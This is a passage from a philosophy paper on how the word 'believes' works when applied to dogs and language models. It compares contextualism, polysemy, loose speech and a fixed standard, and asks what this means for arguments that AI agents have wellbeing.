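A man making coffee finds his scoop empty and tells his wife that the coffee is all gone. A few minutes later, his son asks for a few grounds for a science project, and the man says there may be enough left. His second remark contradicts the first, but he isn't embarrassed. Davis (2007), in *Knowledge claims and context*, explains that the man was speaking loosely. His first remark was false, but he meant that the coffee was close enough to all gone for the purpose of making a pot.

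Davis explains the bank case in the same way. When little depends on whether the bank will be open on Saturday, a speaker who says he knows it will be means that he is close enough to knowing. Once a lot depends on it, he speaks strictly and says he doesn't know. Davis's best evidence is that the speaker seems to take back his earlier claim. If the standard for "knows" had just changed, both claims could be true and he would have nothing to take back.

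Davis also considers the inference "She speaks truly when she says 'I know that p', so she knows that p." It seems valid whatever the speaker's standards, but the parallel inference with "flat" does not. A cyclist used to the Pyrenees may speak truly when he calls a road with a 2% slope flat. Someone out of shape can grant this and still deny that the road is flat, because she wants to know whether it would be an easy ride.

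On a loose-speech account of belief, Ana means that the model is close enough to believing for the purpose of fixing the agent. On Moss's version, strict belief requires certainty. But a dog could be certain, and a model's credence could be 1, without either meeting Ben's other conditions. Anyone extending the theory to dogs and models therefore has to say what else strict belief requires. The strict standard is easy to state for coffee, because "all gone" means that none is left. If strict belief requires every disposition that people associate with a belief, then most human beliefs are beliefs only loosely speaking too, and any weaker requirement still has to be specified.

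Davis distinguishes loose speech from metaphor. Someone who calls caffeinated coffee "high-test", a term for high-octane petrol, doesn't suggest that it is nearly petrol. Similarly, someone who says "The printer thinks the tray is empty" needn't be suggesting that the printer nearly has a belief. Ana's remark is less like a metaphor, because she expects the model to use the same information in other tasks, such as looking up trains.

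### One standard that some people misapply

"Believes" may have a single standard that people apply differently. In a later paper, Davis explains some claims about knowledge in a similar way, arguing that speakers sometimes give different verdicts because they disagree about what is known, while the truth conditions of "knows" stay the same.

Some disputes about animals fit this explanation well. In the nineteenth century, George Romanes inferred that dogs have a general idea of "good to eat". C. Lloyd Morgan replied that a dog might only recognise particular things as good to eat, without thinking about that quality in the abstract. As Curry recounts, Morgan didn't rule out the general idea, but he knew of no independent evidence for it. The two men could have agreed about what it takes to have such an idea.

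People may also apply the standard too generously, since they readily ascribe mental states even to moving triangles in an animation. Or they may apply it too strictly, as Starzak and Newen think Davidson did with animals. Either mistake could explain why Ana and Ben disagree. This explanation is less convincing if they agree on everything the model does and would do. One of them must then be wrong about what belief requires, and it isn't clear what evidence would show which one.

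### Different models of belief

Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, imagines a priest and a deacon who disagree about whether a parishioner believes in the resurrection. The parishioner goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but in Bible study she says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The deacon says she doesn't believe, because he expects the faithful to accept what their pastors teach. The priest says she does, because he thinks taking part in the life of the Church is the surest sign of belief.

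Curry thinks both are right. Each man has his own model of what believing in the resurrection involves, and an ascription is true if the subject's dispositions fit the ascriber's model closely enough. Other interpretationists have looked for a norm that would select one correct interpretation. Davidson chose the interpretation that makes the subject most intelligible as a rational agent, and Dennett chose the one that best predicts what she will do. Bruno Mölder appeals to how ordinary members of a community would interpret her. Curry replies that people ascribe beliefs to understand and predict others, but also to judge and influence them. He cites evidence that cultures differ in how they teach children to think about beliefs, and that people model the beliefs of their own group in more detail.

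His view differs from contextualism in how it can treat the priest and the deacon, who are talking to each other. If their conversation sets a single standard, they can't both be right. Curry can say that they are, because on his view the standard depends on each speaker's model. He allows different models for different purposes, but they must all be models of taking the world to be a certain way, so a priest who counted people as believers because they supported his football team would no longer be talking about belief.

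Curry distinguishes everyday attitudes from inner states, and a creature can also have one without the other. On a demanding model of belief, believing that it is dinner time requires being able to think about time itself, which Curry's cats may be unable to do. They could still have the same inner state that helps to produce the belief in people. The same distinction applies to language models. Ana's remark may be about how the model behaves, whereas researchers who use probes are looking for something inside it.

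### Belief\* and quasi-belief

Another option is to replace "belief" with a new word, such as Schwitzgebel's belief\*. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" in a similar way. A system quasi-believes p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, whether or not it really does. Ana could say that the model quasi-believes Paris is the capital, and Ben could agree without retracting anything he said.

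The new words "quasi-belief" and "belief\*" are useful for stating what people agree on, but they don't explain why people who use "belief" give different verdicts. They also need their own standards, because almost any behaviour fits some interpretation, and someone has to say how well an interpretation must work before it shows quasi-belief. Schwitzgebel's standard for belief\* varies with the ascriber's purposes, so "belief\*" depends on context even if "belief" doesn't.

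### Tests that could tell them apart

The main explanations lead us to expect different things from speakers.

| Test | Contextualism | Polysemy | Loose speech | One fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog and its owner both believe that the cat is up the tree" | Natural, with one standard for both | Odd, if people and dogs need different senses | Natural, if the dog is close enough | Natural, if both meet the standard |
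| Someone raises the standard | Speakers can stand by what they said | Speakers explain which sense they meant | Speakers admit that it was strictly false | Speakers admit a mistake or stand firm |
| Adding "strictly speaking" | Can change the verdict by raising the standard | Needn't change the verdict | Can change the verdict | Shouldn't change the verdict |

Using a word in two very different senses at once makes a joke, as in "The man and his passport both expired." The sentence about the dog and its owner isn't funny, which counts against the idea that "believes" has a separate sense for animals. But this evidence isn't decisive. "The book is heavy but well written" also sounds fine, although "book" refers first to an object and then to a text. Marcus also allows that human and animal belief are two ways of being a belief, so the sentence about the dog could be using a more general sense.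 "Ana and the model both believe that Paris is the capital" sounds acceptable too, at least among engineers. "The clerk and the printer both think the tray is empty" does sound like a joke, as we would expect if talk about the printer's thoughts is metaphorical.

If Ben presses Ana, she might say, "All right, it doesn't really believe that, but it searches as though it does," as we would expect if she had been speaking loosely. A dog's owner is less likely to take the claim back. The philosopher Raimond Gaita, whom Curry quotes, has "not the slightest doubt" that a dog sometimes believes things. So people may be speaking loosely about language models even if they speak literally about dogs.

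Contextualists can also explain Ana's retreat. They often say speakers don't notice when standards shift, so Ana may adopt Ben's standard and wrongly conclude that her earlier remark was false. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because retractions would otherwise be good evidence against it. It would help to ask Ana whether the sentence in her bug report was false or Ben had misunderstood it.

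It is natural to say "Strictly speaking, the model doesn't believe anything," which makes the fixed standard less plausible. But this doesn't help us choose between loose speech and contextualism. "Strictly speaking" could signal that the speaker has stopped approximating, as the loose speech view holds, or it could raise the standard, as contextualism holds.

"He believes it more than the dog does" can compare only how confident the two are, not how many of the conditions for belief each meets. It would be true if the man were sure the cat was in one tree while the dog was already sniffing around another. "Tall" works differently, because "taller" compares people by height, and the shifting threshold for counting as tall is also a height. This difference weakens the analogy between "believes" and "tall" but doesn't refute contextualism, since "everyone" also depends on context and has no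 comparative.

### Are Ana and Ben really disagreeing?

When Ana says that the model believes Paris is the capital, Ben can answer, "No, it doesn't." If they are using different standards, he hasn't denied what she said. But he seems to have, and this is the most serious difficulty for contextualism. If one person calls John tall, meaning for a jockey, and another calls him short, meaning for a basketball player, they stop arguing once they realise what the other meant. People who argue about whether dogs or AI systems have beliefs often carry on after explaining what they mean.

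Polysemy and Curry's view also have trouble explaining the disagreement between Ana and Ben. The loose-speech explanation does better, because Ana's words contradict Ben's even if what she means doesn't. The fixed standard explains the disagreement most simply, since only one of them says something true.

It is less clear how strongly ordinary speakers feel that such claims conflict. In the debate about "knows", DeRose denies that the two claims in the bank case seem contradictory, partly because of what his students have told him. Davis objects that the students may not have separated what the speaker said from what she meant. An experiment by Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues, which Vesga and colleagues describe, suggests a better way to find out. Adults and children aged five to ten said that two people who disagree about the size of germs can't both be right, but that two people who disagree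 about the prettiest colour can. Their answers about whether there is one God or many fell in between. Researchers could ask whether Ana and Ben can both be right, after making clear that the two agree about how the model behaves.

Contextualists can also reply that Ana and Ben really do disagree, but about which standard to use rather than about the model. Suppose their company has to tell customers whether its assistant has beliefs. Ana and Ben can't both get their way, and one may say "It does" and the other "It doesn't" to push the company towards the standard they each prefer.

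More facts about the model won't settle such a dispute by themselves, but they can help once people agree on a purpose. If the company wants to help engineers predict failures, Ana's standard is better. If it wants customers to know how far they can rely on the assistant's sincerity, Ben's is better, because customers who hear that the assistant has beliefs may assume too much. Curry similarly argues that which model the priest and the deacon should use depends on what they are trying to do. The deacon might do better to adopt the priest's model when counselling the parishioner, but this wouldn't make his earlier verdict false.

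People sometimes use "belief" for different purposes. Schwitzgebel wants to keep the word for the overall pattern of how someone acts and reacts, because he thinks that is what people care about most. Eric Mandelbaum wants to use it for inner states because he thinks this will help cognitive science. If both are right about what their proposals would achieve, they could use two words. But many people who deny that dogs have beliefs think they are reporting a fact about dogs, not recommending a use of a word. Contextualists have to say that these people misunderstand their own dispute.

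### From belief to wellbeing

The choice of explanation matters when people draw moral conclusions from claims about belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI agents may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. One version of the argument runs like this:

1. Some AI agents have beliefs and desires.
2. Anything with beliefs and desires has wellbeing, because it is good for a subject to get what it desires.
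3. So some AI agents have wellbeing.

Belief matters here because, on many theories, a desire is partly a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. The argument is valid only if the standards for "beliefs" and "desires" stay the same throughout. The Smallville agent that planned a Valentine's Day party supports the first premise if having beliefs and desires only means that ascribing them lets us predict behaviour. But a chess program also wants to win in this sense, and few people think that losing is bad for it. If belief and desire require conscious experience, the second premise is more plausible, but nobody knows whether the first is true.

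A contextualist can accept that the argument is valid when someone states all of it in one conversation, because a single standard then applies to both premises. But people may accept the first premise while discussing software and the second while discussing ethics, then combine them even though the standards differ. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that both premises are true on one standard, perhaps one based on the causal roles of belief and desire. They would then have to defend the second premise for anything that meets that standard, including a subject with no feelings.

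Polysemy has the same consequence, since the argument fails if "belief" changes sense between the premises. So does Curry's view, if the premises rely on different models of belief, or if one is about everyday attitudes and the other about inner states. New terms make the gap easy to see. If the argument starts from an agent's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, it can conclude that the agent has wellbeing only by adding the premise that these are enough for wellbeing.

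On the loose-speech account, the words keep their meaning, so the argument is valid as stated. But if the first premise is only loosely true, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because an agent that is close enough to having beliefs for an engineer's purposes may not be close enough for wellbeing. Only someone who thinks that "belief" and "desire" have fixed standards, and that people speak strictly, can ignore these worries. She still has to show that both premises are true, which requires knowing what the standards are.
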